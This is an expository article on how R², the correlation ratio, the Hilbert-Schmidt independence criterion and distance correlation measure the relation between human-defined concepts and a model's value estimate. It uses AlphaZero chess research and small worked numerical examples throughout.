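# R², the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion and distance correlation as measures of how concepts relate to a model's outputs

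## What is being measured when a concept is related to a model's output?

Interpretability is the part of AI research that studies how trained models arrive at their outputs. Much of it works with concepts, which are properties of an input that people can name and score, such as a material advantage in chess. Researchers often ask whether a concept goes together with the model's output, for example whether a chess model's estimate of one side's chances rises when that side has more pieces. A researcher who has recorded both quantities for many positions can summarize their relationship with one of several statistics. R² is the share of one variable's variance that a fitted regression, normally a straight line, accounts for. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) starts from how similar pairs of inputs are on each variable, and distance correlation starts from how far apart they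 are. These measures can disagree badly on the same data, and knowing exactly what each one compares helps explain why.

### The value estimate

The output is a value estimate, V, a single number that predicts how well things will turn out from a given state. AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, is an example. Its neural network takes in a chess position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and, separately, the expected outcome of the game, which is V. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) places V strictly between −1 and 1. The network always receives the board from the side of the player to move, so a V near 1 predicts a win for that player, a V near −1 predicts a loss, and 0 means balanced chances. During play AlphaZero also runs a tree search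 through possible continuations, but V is the network's estimate before any search.

V is an estimate, and it can be wrong. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, has a formal notion of the value of a state, which Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, write as

V^π(s) = E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t) | s_0 = s ],

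the expected sum of the rewards R that follow from state s under a policy π, with a factor γ that shrinks rewards further in the future. In chess, where the only reward is the result and nothing needs shrinking, the sum comes down to the expected result. The network's V approximates this quantity. A relation between a concept and V is therefore a fact about the network's estimates, and it may hold precisely because the network misjudges the positions where the concept occurs.

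### Where the concept record comes from

For each input that yields a V, the researcher also needs a number C for the concept. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any user-defined function that maps the network's input to a real number. Their simplest example returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts return whole numbers, such as the difference in pawns, or values on a continuous scale. These functions don't depend on the network, so the same C can be used with any chess model at any stage of training.

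*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) loosely describes a concept as a unit of knowledge, then defines its presence as c(x) = 1 if input x contains the concept and c(x) = 0 if it does not. Concept presence is thus a yes-or-no record, while a concept score is a graded record of how strongly the concept holds. Recording only presence can hide some relations that a score would reveal.

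A hand-written function can produce either. Chess has many such functions because programmers spent decades turning chess theory into formulas. McGrath and colleagues took most of their graded concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose evaluation adds up terms such as material, mobility, king safety and threats, and they wrote 116 more functions for features such as forks, pins and contested files. The choice of an old engine is deliberate. Stockfish relied on handcrafted evaluation from 2008 until version 12 in 2020, when a small neural network became its main evaluation. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) uses the Stockfish 8 terms so that its measurements stay comparable with the AlphaZero work.

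Where no formula exists, people can label the inputs. If a strong player marks which positions in a set have, say, a weak king, the labels record concept presence. If the player instead rates each position from 0 to 10, they give a concept score. Labels can also sort inputs into several classes. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses such classes for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. It gives the number of targets still empty as an illustration, but the concepts it studies depend partly on the agent's own behaviour. One of them records the direction from which the agent will next step onto a given square, which is known only after the agent has played the level. Some dependence between such a concept and the agent's output therefore exists by construction.

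A third source is a probe, a small model trained to predict a concept from the network's activations, which are the numbers its internal layers compute. Each layer of AlphaZero has 16,384 activations. McGrath and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of these to each graded concept, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. For yes-or-no concepts, they passed the sum through a logistic function, which converts it to a value between 0 and 1. In both cases the probe's raw output is a concept score, which becomes concept presence only when someone picks a cut-off.

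The projection on an internal direction is a closely related measure. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) looks for a vector v in the activation space of a chess-playing transformer whose product with the activations is larger for positions with the concept than for positions without it. A new position's score is then the projection of its activations on v. Schut and colleagues also project activations on concept vectors. In one place they call the result "presence", which can be confusing because a projection is a concept score and varies by degree.

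Scores can always be converted to labels of present or absent. Schut and colleagues did this with Stockfish's terms by counting a concept as present in the 5% of positions that score highest. A position just below the cutoff then gets the same 0 as a position with no trace of the concept, and the researcher's choice of cutoff determines how common the concept is.

### Encoding the concept and varying with it

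Probes test whether the activations encode C, meaning that a simple model can predict C from them. Readers of this literature easily confuse this with the question considered here, which is whether the output V varies with C.

R² is used for both measurements, which makes them easy to confuse. McGrath and colleagues report an R² above 0.75 for Stockfish 8's overall score, from the tenth layer on and after 64,000 training steps. This measures how well activations predict the concept and doesn't involve V. Even a high R² of this kind needs a baseline, because C is a function of the input, so the input already contains everything needed to compute it. The researchers therefore trained the same probes on the raw input and on random targets to see what the network's computation had added.

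They then used a separate regression to relate concepts to V, and its results can differ from those of the probes. For example, probes of well-trained networks recovered Stockfish's imbalance term, which scores the mix of pieces that each side holds, best at an early layer and much less well at later ones. When the researchers predicted V from six Stockfish concepts together, imbalance contributed almost nothing. Conversely, V may vary with a concept that no probe finds in the network, if both vary with the material balance. Whether the network uses a concept to compute V is a third question, which Bush and colleagues investigated for their agent by altering its activations and observing its behavior.

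### Independence, and the shapes that dependence takes

C and V are independent when knowing one leaves the distribution of the other unchanged. For variables with a limited number of values this means that

P(C = c and V = v) = P(C = c) × P(V = v)

for every pair of values c and v. If the equation fails for even one pair, the variables are dependent. Dependence has no direction, and it carries no claim about causes.

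Equivalently, two variables are dependent if some function of one correlates with some function of the other, which is how *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024) introduces HSIC. Ordinary (Pearson) correlation detects only straight-line relations, but these functions can take any form. For example, C may be uncorrelated with V but correlated with V², or with a function that returns 1 whenever V exceeds 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Establishing independence requires ruling out a correlation for every pair of functions.

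A linear measure is enough when there is good reason to expect a linear relationship. *Recurrent Off-policy Baselines for Memory-based Continuous Control* (2021) uses Pearson correlation to compare two networks that estimate the value of the same actions, arguing that both train towards the same target and so there is no reason to expect a nonlinear relationship. There is no comparable argument for a human concept and a value estimate, which can be related in at least four ways.

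In a linear relation, each extra unit of C shifts the average of V by the same amount. Material may have a nearly linear relation to V in nearly level positions, where one extra pawn is worth about as much as the next.

A relation can also be monotone but curved. V cannot exceed 1, so winning a rook adds little to V for a player who is already a queen up. The average of V keeps rising with C, but by less and less. If V were the hyperbolic tangent of C/2, for example, the first unit of advantage would raise V from 0 to 0.46, the second would raise it to 0.76, and the next two together would raise it only to 0.96. McGrath and colleagues used a curve of this kind to predict V from piece counts because V is bounded.

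In a non-monotone relation, the average of V rises over some values of the concept and falls over others. The number of pawn moves in front of a castled king might be related to V in this way. One move gives the king an escape square, but three or four remove its cover, so V would first rise and then fall.

Lastly, the spread of V can change with the concept while its average stays the same. For example, a concept might measure how sharp a position is by counting both players' threats. V stays near 0 in quiet positions and is often close to 1 or −1 in sharp ones. Its average is still near 0 in sharp positions, because the threats favour the opponent about as often as the player to move. Knowing that a position is sharp doesn't help predict who is winning, but V is probably far from 0, so V and the concept are statistically dependent.

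The shape of the relation between C and V may depend on whose perspective each is measured from. Suppose C is White's material minus Black's, while V is measured from the perspective of the player to move. V then rises with C when White is to move and falls with C when Black is to move. If the data contain equal numbers of both, the average of V is about the same at every level of C, and only the spread grows as the material gap widens. The mismatch of signs has turned a linear relation into a change of spread. This mistake is easy to make with Stockfish's terms, because McGrath and colleagues describe the "total" version of a concept as White minus Black, whereas *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* sorts the terms by current player and opponent.

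### A small example

In a simplified version of the sharp-position case, a model's output V is −1 for a lost position, 0 for a drawn one and 1 for a won one, each with probability 1/3. The concept C, "decisive position", is 1 when V is not 0, and 0 otherwise.

| Position | V | C | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| lost | −1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| drawn | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| won | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

This concept is legitimate, though nobody would choose it in practice. The model computes V from the position, so C is a function of the position too.

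The two variables are dependent. The probability that C = 0 and V = 0 is 1/3, whereas independence would require 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. V determines C, since C equals V² in every row. C determines V only when C = 0, where V must be 0. When C = 1, V is equally likely to be −1 or 1. The average of V is 0 for both values of C, because the wins and losses cancel when C = 1.

The shape of the relation can be described in two ways, depending on which variable comes first. As C changes, the average of V stays at 0 but its spread changes. As V runs from −1 to 1, C drops from 1 to 0 and climbs back to 1, so the relation is non-monotone. A measure that uses only the average of V cannot detect this relation, however much data is available.

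### The true value and the estimate

The probabilities in the table were invented for the example. For a real model they are unknown, so a researcher has to estimate a measure's true value, the one the full distribution of inputs would give, from a sample. The estimate can differ a good deal from the true value. Suppose a sample from the small example contains three won positions, one lost and two drawn. The average of V is then (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 among the decisive positions and 0 among the drawn ones, so the concept seems to raise V even though it does not. With six thousand positions, a gap of that size would be almost impossible.

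*Robust Independence Tests with Finite Sample Guarantees for Synchronous Stochastic Linear Systems* (2023) requires a dependence measure to have a true value of zero if and only if the variables are independent, and an estimator that converges to the true value as the sample grows. The rate of convergence varies. For HSIC with a fixed, bounded kernel (a function that scores how similar two data points are), *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* gives a typical error proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times the data.

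More data does not correct for sampling from the wrong distribution, however. McGrath and colleagues drew their positions from 100,000 games in a database of human chess, and for yes-or-no concepts they balanced the sets so that half the positions had the concept. Both decisions affect the true value of the measure. Balancing the small example in the same way would make decisive positions half of the data instead of two thirds, and V would be 0 half of the time. The link between C and V would be the same in every position, but a measure computed on the balanced set could converge to a different value.

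## What does R² capture, and what does it miss?

R² compares the errors of a regression with the errors from predicting the average of V for every position. It is close to 1 if knowing the concept C removes most of the error, and 0 if it removes none.

### From least squares to a squared correlation

A linear regression predicts V with a straight line, a + bC. The method of least squares picks the a and b that minimise the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of (V − a − bC)² over the data. The MSE is hard to interpret alone because it depends on the units of V. If someone rescaled V from its range of −1 to 1 to a range of 0 to 1, every error would halve and the MSE would fall to a quarter, though the predictions would be no better. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, give this as the reason for comparing the MSE with the total variance, as the usual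 definition does:

R² = 1 − MSE/MST.

Here MST, the "mean of squares total", is the average squared distance between V and its average. On the data used for the fit, R² lies between 0 and 1. The fitted line can't predict V worse than the average does, because a flat line at the average is one of the possible fits.

With a single concept, the best slope is b = Cov(C, V)/Var(C), and the line passes through the averages of both variables. Putting this slope into the MSE gives

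MSE = Var(V) − Cov(C, V)²/Var(C),

and since the MST is simply Var(V),

R² = Cov(C, V)² / (Var(C) × Var(V)).

For a straight-line fit with one concept, R² is the square of the Pearson correlation between C and V, so it is the same whether the line predicts V from C or C from V. The two lines usually have different slopes, whose product is R². If the regression uses a curve or several concepts, R² can depend on the direction of prediction.

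### Relations that cancel and relations that bend

In the small example, where C marks the decisive positions, the average of V is 0 and the average of C is 2/3. The product CV is −1 for a lost position, 0 for a drawn one and 1 for a won one, so its average is 0 too. Therefore

Cov(C, V) = E[CV] − E[C] × E[V] = 0 − 2/3 × 0 = 0,

and R² = 0. As V increases, the fall in C and the equal rise that follows cancel. The best line for predicting C from V is flat at 2/3, even though V determines C exactly.

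Curvature alone does much less damage. Let X be uniform on (−1, 1) and let Y = X³. Both variables average 0, so the covariance is E[X⁴] = 1/5. The variances are E[X²] = 1/3 and E[X⁶] = 1/7, which gives

R² = (1/5)² / (1/3 × 1/7) = 21/25 = 0.84.

The best line, Y = 0.6X, describes the curve rather badly. At X = 0.5 it predicts 0.3, but the true value is 0.125. R² is still high because the line and the curve both rise from left to right, so a high R² is poor evidence that a relation is linear. For Y = X², the covariance is E[X³] = 0, so R² is 0, even though X also determines Y completely.

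A straight line fits a value estimate that flattens near its limits even better than it fits the cubic. If V is the hyperbolic tangent of C/2 and C is uniform between −4 and 4, R² is about 0.97. Even if V jumped from −1 to 1 at C = 0 and were otherwise flat, R² would be 0.75. R² can still be low for a rising curve if nearly all of the rise happens at the extremes. For Y = X²¹, it is only 0.24. A concept that hardly affects V until it is very strong might behave this way.

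Whether the rising and falling parts of a relation cancel also depends on which inputs the researcher samples. With X uniform on (0, 1) instead of (−1, 1), only the rising half of Y = X² remains, and R² goes from 0 to 0.94. The same could happen with pawn moves in front of a castled king, if V first rises and then falls with their number. A clear linear trend in a sample with few badly exposed kings might disappear in a sample with more of them.

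### R² on held-out data

R² tends to be too high on the data used for the fit, because the line also fits chance variation in the sample. The previous section's sample of six positions, with three won, one lost and two drawn, is an extreme case. Least squares gives a = 0 and b = 0.5, so the line predicts 0 for drawn positions and 0.5 for decisive ones. R² on this sample is 0.1, although its true value is 0.

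The usual remedy is to score the line on held-out data, meaning positions that played no part in the fit. Suppose that a third of the new positions are lost, a third drawn and a third won. The line's squared errors are 2.25, 0 and 0.25, so the MSE is 5/6. Predicting 0 every time, which is the average of the new positions, gives an error of only 2/3. Hence

R² = 1 − (5/6)/(2/3) = −0.25.

Held-out R² can be negative because it is no longer the square of a correlation. Hawinkel and colleagues treat it as a comparison between two prediction models, the regression and the plain average, with a range from minus infinity to 1. A positive R² is the share of the average's squared error that the regression removes, while a negative R² means that the average predicts better than the regression.

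The baseline average can come from either the training data or the test data. Hawinkel and colleagues use the training average, since someone making real predictions wouldn't know the average of the new data. In the example, the training average is 1/3, its error on the new positions is 7/9, and R² becomes −0.07. McGrath and colleagues, who scored their probes of AlphaZero on 30,000 held-out positions, used the average of those positions, which is a slightly stricter baseline. The choice matters only for small samples, because using the training average raises the baseline's expected error by a factor of (n + 1)/n, where n is the number of training positions. That factor is 7/6 for six positions and practically 1 for the 100,000 on which McGrath and colleagues trained their probes of graded concepts.

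If there are too few positions to set some aside for testing, the researcher can use cross-validation. They split the data into several parts, fit the regression on all but one, score it on the part left out, and repeat until every part has been left out once. Each position is then predicted by a regression that wasn't fitted to it. The score still depends on the amount of training data, because a regression fitted to few positions predicts less well.

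### The correlation ratio

A straight line is only one way of predicting V from C. By the criterion of squared error, the best possible prediction is the average of V at each level of C, written E[V | C]. The correlation ratio is the share of V's variance that these averages account for:

correlation ratio = Var(E[V | C]) / Var(V).

The rest of the variance is the spread of V within each level of C. No function of C can predict V with a higher true R² than this ratio. For Y = X³, the ratio for predicting Y from X is 1, while the linear R² is 0.84. For Y = X², the ratio is also 1, but the linear R² is 0. The ratio equals the linear R² when the averages of V lie on a straight line, as they always do for a concept with only two values.

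In sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's inputs contribute to variation in its output, the same quantity is called the first-order Sobol index. For an input X₁ and output Y, the index is Var(E[Y | X₁])/Var(Y). Substituting C for X₁ and V for Y gives the correlation ratio. Engineers often vary a simulation's inputs independently, in which case the first-order indices add up to at most 1, and any shortfall comes from interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. But chess concepts tend to vary together, so their correlation ratios can add up to more than 1.

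Interactions can also hide a relation completely. In the earlier case of mismatched perspectives, C is White's material lead and V is measured from the point of view of the player to move. The lead and the side to move each have a first-order index close to 0, but together they predict V quite well.

Da Veiga (2013), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis with Dependence Measures*, objects that variance-based indices consider only the output's variance, and proposes distance correlation and HSIC as alternatives. *New improvements in the use of dependence measures for sensitivity analysis* (2014) reports that these measures can lead to radically different conclusions from Sobol indices when inputs interact.

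Unlike the linear R², the correlation ratio depends on which variable is being predicted. In the small example, the average of V is the same at both levels of the concept C, so the ratio is 0 for predicting V from C, and even a very flexible regression would explain none of V's variance. The ratio is 1 for predicting C from V, because the averages of C at each value of V reproduce C exactly.

A correlation ratio of 0 doesn't rule out useful predictions of another kind. In *An Interpretable Measure for Quantifying Predictive Dependence between Continuous Random Variables*, Assunção, Figueiredo and colleagues (2025) propose a measure based on how much one variable helps in guessing the other's value to within a small interval. They apply it to Y = X² plus a little noise, with X uniform on (−1, 1), and get 0.913 for predicting Y from X and 0.696 for predicting X from Y. The correlation ratio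 for predicting X from Y is 0 because X averages 0 whatever the value of Y, even though a Y of 0.25 means that X is probably close to −0.5 or 0.5.

### Estimating the ratio with flexible regression

Estimating the correlation ratio requires the average of V at each value of C. A difference in pawns takes few values, so these averages can be computed directly from the data. But when the concept score is continuous, almost every position has its own value of C, and each "average" is then just a single V. Computed this way, the ratio would be 1 even for a concept made of random numbers.

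Flexible regression deals with this by pooling positions that have similar values of C. A spline joins short polynomial curves into one smooth curve. A regression tree cuts the range of C into intervals and predicts the average of V in each. A small neural network can learn a curve without anyone choosing its form in advance. If these methods minimise squared error, all three approximate E[V | C], so their held-out R² estimates the correlation ratio.

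Even a crude tree can capture a relation that a line misses. Suppose Y = X², with X uniform on (−1, 1), and the tree cuts the range at −0.5 and 0.5. It predicts 1/12 in the middle interval and 7/12 in the outer two, which gives an R² of 0.70. More cuts bring the score closer to 1 if there is enough data. But each extra cut leaves fewer positions per interval, which makes the averages less reliable when the data are noisy. The held-out R² therefore usually falls somewhat short of the true ratio, and a low score may result from the regression rather than from a weak relation.

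McGrath and colleagues interpret R² in terms of predictive V-information, which measures how much information an observer with limited computational means can access. (V here refers to the family of functions the observer may use, not the value estimate.) If the observer can use only linear functions, this information is proportional to the R² of the best linear prediction. A spline or tree allows more functions, so an increase in held-out R² shows how much predictable variation the line missed.

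### AlphaZero's value regression

McGrath and colleagues used a regression with a fixed curve to relate concepts to AlphaZero's V. Their model was

predicted V = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b),

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the concepts, and the regression chooses the weights w and the constant b. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is also the last step in the network's own computation of V. Since tanh always rises, a concept with a positive weight can only raise the prediction, and the model can't represent a concept that helps at first and then hurts.

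McGrath and colleagues fitted the model on 100,000 distinct positions and tested it on 30,000 others. They repeated the fit for copies of the network saved at different points in training. In the first version, the concepts were the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, and they used only positions where at least one of these numbers differed between the players. Dividing each piece's weight by the pawn's weight gives the piece's value in pawns. These values approached the commonly accepted ones after 128,000 training steps.

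The piece values appear in a plot, but an earlier experiment provides numbers for a similar model. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) used the same tanh formula to predict game results from piece counts in 10,000 positions from AlphaZero's games against itself. It found values of 3.05 pawns for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen, compared with 3, 3, 5 and 9 in the most common textbook system. The regression's target was game results rather than V, though the network learns V by predicting such results.

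McGrath and colleagues found that squared error systematically underestimated the piece weights, so they minimised the average absolute error instead. This affects R² because minimising absolute error fits the median of V rather than its average. In the six-position sample, the median among decisive positions is 1, so a tanh regression would predict nearly 1 for all four of them, including the lost one. Its MSE would be about 4/6, against a variance of 5/9, giving an R² of about −0.2 on the data used for the fit. R² is guaranteed to be non-negative only when a least-squares fit with a constant term is scored on its own training data. McGrath and colleagues report their value regression through its weights, for which this problem doesn't arise in the same form.

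The second version used six of Stockfish's concepts: material, imbalance, king safety, mobility, space and threats. The researchers divided each concept by its standard deviation, so that a weight reflects the effect of a typical change in the concept, whatever units Stockfish uses. In the peer-reviewed 2022 paper, McGrath and colleagues report that no weight differed significantly from zero before training. The weights for material and space were significant from 2,000 steps on, and those for king safety, threats and mobility only after 8,000. These last three weights grew substantially from 32,000 steps on, at about the time when probes began to recover the same concepts much better from the activations. In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues had instead reported that material came into use at 16,000 steps and that space emerged late, with a low weight. Material comes before king safety,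 threats and mobility in both accounts, but the position of space is uncertain.

### What the coefficients add

R² does not show whether a concept raises or lowers V, because correlations of 0.6 and −0.6 both give an R² of 0.36. The direction is given by the sign of the coefficient. If a measure of how exposed the player's king is had a positive coefficient, that would be surprising and worth investigating, but R² alone would not show it.

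The coefficient also gives the size of the effect. If V were exactly 0.1 times the pawn difference in one model and 0.2 times in another, R² would be 1 for both, although a pawn moves the second model's estimate twice as much. For a straight line, the connection is

R² = b² × Var(C)/Var(V),

so R² depends on how widely the concept varies in the sample. Suppose that each extra pawn adds 0.1 to V on average, and that everything else contributes independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the pawn difference has a standard deviation of 1, R² is 0.10. If it has a standard deviation of 3, R² is 0.50, with the same slope. Leaving out positions with equal piece counts, as McGrath and colleagues did, would tend to raise R² for this reason, without any change in what a pawn is worth to the network.

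Comparing coefficients can reveal differences that R² misses. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, a knight is worth only 1.8 pawns and a queen 5.92 in a chess variant where pawns can also move sideways. Piece counts could predict results equally well in this variant and in standard chess, so R² could be the same for both even though the pawn is much stronger in the variant.

In the tanh model, a concept's weight describes a change inside the function, so its effect on V shrinks as V approaches 1 or −1. At a predicted V of 0.9, a small advantage adds only about a fifth of what it adds at 0. A weight also depends on which other concepts are in the regression. For example, the weight for mobility describes what happens when mobility changes while material, threats and the other three concepts stay fixed, which they seldom do in real games.

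## How does the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion detect nonlinear dependence?

In the small example, where C marks the decisive positions, V and C have a covariance of 0, but V² and C are identical, so squaring V reveals the dependence. *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues, 2005) introduced HSIC, which covers squaring and infinitely many other transformations in one calculation, so nobody has to guess the right one.

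### From one covariance to many

HSIC relies on a result stated in *Adaptive test of independence based on HSIC measures* (2019), that V and C are independent if and only if Cov(f(V), g(C)) = 0 for every pair of bounded continuous functions f and g. When V and C are dependent, the difficulty is finding a pair whose covariance is nonzero.

Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, give an example with two variables X and Y that each take the values −1, 0 and 1. X is non-zero only when Y is 0, so they are dependent, yet their covariance is 0. But if f returns 1 when X is non-zero and g returns 1 when Y is 0, the covariance of f(X) and g(Y) is 1/4. Kanagawa and colleagues call choosing f and g a chicken-and-egg problem, because choosing them well requires knowing how X and Y are related, which is what the researcher wants to find out.

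HSIC avoids the problem by using one family of functions of V and another of C, each defined by a kernel. It adds up the squared covariances between functions from the two families. Squaring keeps positive and negative covariances from cancelling.

### What a kernel stands for

A kernel k(v, v′) is a function that scores the similarity of two data points. HSIC requires kernels that can be written as an inner product of features, meaning that one computes the same list of features for both points, multiplies the lists item by item and adds up the results. For example,

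(1 + vv′)² = 1 + 2vv′ + v²v′²

is the inner product of the features 1, √2·v and v². This kernel therefore stands for V, V² and all their weighted sums. If the kernel for the concept is simply cc′, whose only feature is C itself, HSIC in the small example is

Cov(√2·V, C)² + Cov(V², C)² = 0 + (2/9)² ≈ 0.049.

The constant feature adds nothing, because a constant has no covariance with anything. This kernel finds the dependence, but it would miss any relation that leaves both V and V² uncorrelated with C. The Gaussian kernel is a more common choice:

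k(v, v′) = exp(−(v − v′)²/2s²).

The Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features, one for each power of v, all multiplied by a factor that shrinks for large v. It returns 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth s sets how close two values must be to count as similar. With s = 1, two values of V that differ by 1 have a similarity of 0.61, and two that differ by 2 have a similarity of 0.14.

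A kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space consists of the functions that can be built from its features. The cross-covariance operator gives the covariances between functions in V's space and functions in C's. If both lists of features are finite, the operator is a matrix with a row for each feature of V and a column for each feature of C. HSIC is the squared Hilbert-Schmidt norm of this operator, which for a matrix is the sum of the squared entries.

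Equivalently, HSIC is the sum of the operator's squared singular values, each of which gives the strength of a separate pattern of dependence. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use HSIC in this form to remove attributes such as gender from a language model's representations while keeping information useful for other tasks. They point out that optimising the total alone is likely to sacrifice the weaker patterns. The total also doesn't show someone reading the score which functions of V and C are correlated.

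Kanagawa and colleagues show that HSIC is also the average of Cov(F(V), G(C))² when F and G are random functions whose values vary together as the kernels prescribe. In the small example, only three values of F and two values of G matter, and the covariance works out as

Cov(F(V), G(C)) = 2/9 × [(F(−1) + F(1))/2 − F(0)] × [G(1) − G(0)].

The bracket with F compares the function's value in the middle with the average of its values at the ends. The two are equal for a straight line, which is why R² detects no dependence. A random curve usually bends, so the square of this bracket is positive on average. For Gaussian kernels with s = 1, the squares of the F and G brackets average 0.355 and 0.787, so HSIC is (2/9)² × 0.355 × 0.787 ≈ 0.0138.

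### Computing HSIC from similarities

In practice nobody lists features or draws random functions. Gretton and colleagues showed that HSIC can be computed from the similarities alone. If k is the kernel for V and l the kernel for C,

HSIC = E[k(V, V′) l(C, C′)] + E[k(V, V′)] × E[l(C, C′)] − 2 E[k(V, V′) l(C, C″)].

Here V and C come from one random position, V′ and C′ from a second, and C″ from a third. The first term is high if positions with similar values of V also tend to have similar values of C. If V and C are independent, each term equals E[k] × E[l] before it is multiplied by its coefficient (1, 1 or −2), so the sum is 0. In the small example, the formula gives 0.5269 + 0.5223 − 2 × 0.5177 = 0.0138.

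For a sample of n positions, the similarities fill two n × n matrices, K for V and L for C. The estimate that Gretton and colleagues proposed is

tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)²,

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and H is the centring matrix, which has 1 − 1/n on the diagonal and −1/n everywhere else. Multiplying K by H on both sides subtracts the row and column averages and adds back the overall average, so that every row and column sums to 0. The trace is then the same as multiplying the two centred matrices entry by entry and adding up the products.

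These are the centred matrices for the small example, with s = 1 for both kernels:

| | V: lost | V: drawn | V: won | C: lost | C: drawn | C: won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lost | 0.472 | −0.079 | −0.393 | 0.087 | −0.175 | 0.087 |
| drawn | −0.079 | 0.158 | −0.079 | −0.175 | 0.350 | −0.175 |
| won | −0.393 | −0.079 | 0.472 | 0.087 | −0.175 | 0.087 |

Lost and won positions are far apart in V but identical in C, so their entries have opposite signs and lower the total. The entries that involve the drawn position have matching signs and raise the total by a larger amount. The nine products add up to 0.124.

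Dividing by n² = 9 gives 0.0138, the true value, since the three equally likely rows are the whole distribution. Dividing by (n − 1)² = 4 gives 0.031. Both conventions are in use, and Akbari and colleagues divide by n². With 30,000 positions the difference is negligible, but K and L each have 900 million entries. Larsen and Alexanderian's *Kernel Tuning for the HSIC-Based Global Sensitivity Analysis of High-Dimensional Models* (2026) uses an algorithm that works through the matrices one column at a time, which saves memory but not much computation. The n² and (n − 1)² estimators are both biased, but an unbiased one exists.

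### When HSIC = 0 means independence

If V and C are independent, the true HSIC is 0 for any choice of kernels. A true HSIC of 0 implies independence only if the kernels represent large enough families of functions. It is sufficient for both kernels to be universal, meaning that their functions can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. *Adaptive test of independence based on HSIC measures* objects that universality is very limiting and suits only compact domains, which for numbers means closed and bounded sets. V stays between −1 and 1, but a concept score may have no natural limit, so its domain may not be compact.

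A less restrictive condition is that each kernel is characteristic, meaning that any two different distributions give different averages for at least one of its functions. The kernel (1 + vv′)² isn't characteristic because it can't separate two distributions with the same mean and variance. Gaussian, Laplace and Matérn kernels are, and Kanagawa and colleagues state that with any of these for both variables, HSIC is 0 exactly when the variables are independent. Even this condition is stricter than necessary, since the kernels only have to separate the joint distribution of V and C from the one V and C would have if they were independent.

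The guarantee doesn't cover how large HSIC is when the variables are dependent. *Kernel-based Tests for Joint Independence* (2016) notes that the kernel determines how well HSIC detects a given type of dependence, and that a kernel that isn't characteristic can be the better choice if it suits the expected dependence. For instance, a researcher with good reason to expect a parabola could use the kernel (1 + vv′)², which concentrates on the relevant functions.

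### Linear kernels and normalised HSIC

With the linear kernels vv′ and cc′, the only features are V and C themselves, so HSIC reduces to Cov(V, C)². In matrix form, the centred K has entries (vᵢ − v̄)(vⱼ − v̄), where v̄ is the average of V, and the centred L has the same form. Multiplying them entry by entry, summing the products and dividing by n² gives the same squared covariance. When the variables are vectors, linear HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between their components. *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) warns that linear HSIC tests only linear relations, and that a value of 0 establishes independence only for jointly Gaussian variables.

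Normalised HSIC divides by the geometric mean of each variable's HSIC with itself:

normalised HSIC = HSIC(V, C) / √(HSIC(V, V) × HSIC(C, C)).

For linear kernels, HSIC(V, V) is Var(V)² and HSIC(C, C) is Var(C)², so normalised HSIC is Cov(V, C)²/(Var(V) × Var(C)). This is the R² of a linear regression with one concept, which is therefore a special case of normalised HSIC.

Normalised HSIC always lies between 0 and 1. Machine-learning researchers also call it centred kernel alignment (CKA), because it is the cosine of the angle between the two centred kernel matrices when each is treated as one long vector. In the small example with s = 1, HSIC(V, V) is 0.0893 and HSIC(C, C) is 0.0306, so

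normalised HSIC = 0.0138/√(0.0893 × 0.0306) ≈ 0.264.

Using n² or (n − 1)² in the estimates gives the same score, since the factor cancels. The score is not a share of variance, and it doesn't mean that one variable predicts 26.4% of the other. A score of 1 requires the centred matrices to be proportional, which means that the same positions must be similar under both V and C. V determines C completely in this example, but the score is below 1 because V separates wins from losses and C doesn't.

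Chun, Jeong and Kim's robotics paper *Sparse Imagination for Efficient Visual World Model Planning* (2025) uses normalised HSIC to measure the dependence between a set of image patches and the true state of a simulated environment. The score stayed high even when they dropped a large part of the patches at random. Some researchers use the name "normalised HSIC" for a different quantity, obtained by rescaling the cross-covariance operator itself, so it helps to check the formula before comparing a published score with a CKA value.

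### What the bandwidth does

The choice of s = 1 was arbitrary, and it strongly affects the result. The table below varies the bandwidths of both kernels together. Its last column shows another concept for comparison, "won position", which is 1 only when V = 1. V also determines this concept completely, but the relation is monotone and has an R² of 0.75.

| Bandwidth s | HSIC, decisive | Normalised HSIC, decisive | Normalised HSIC, won |
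|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.148 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.0138 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.00044 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.0000085 | 0.02 | 0.75 |

With a wide kernel, the random functions F are almost straight between −1 and 1. The average of their values at −1 and 1 is therefore close to their value at 0, so they hardly correlate with "decisive position". Their values still differ between wins and losses, which is enough to give "won position" a high score.

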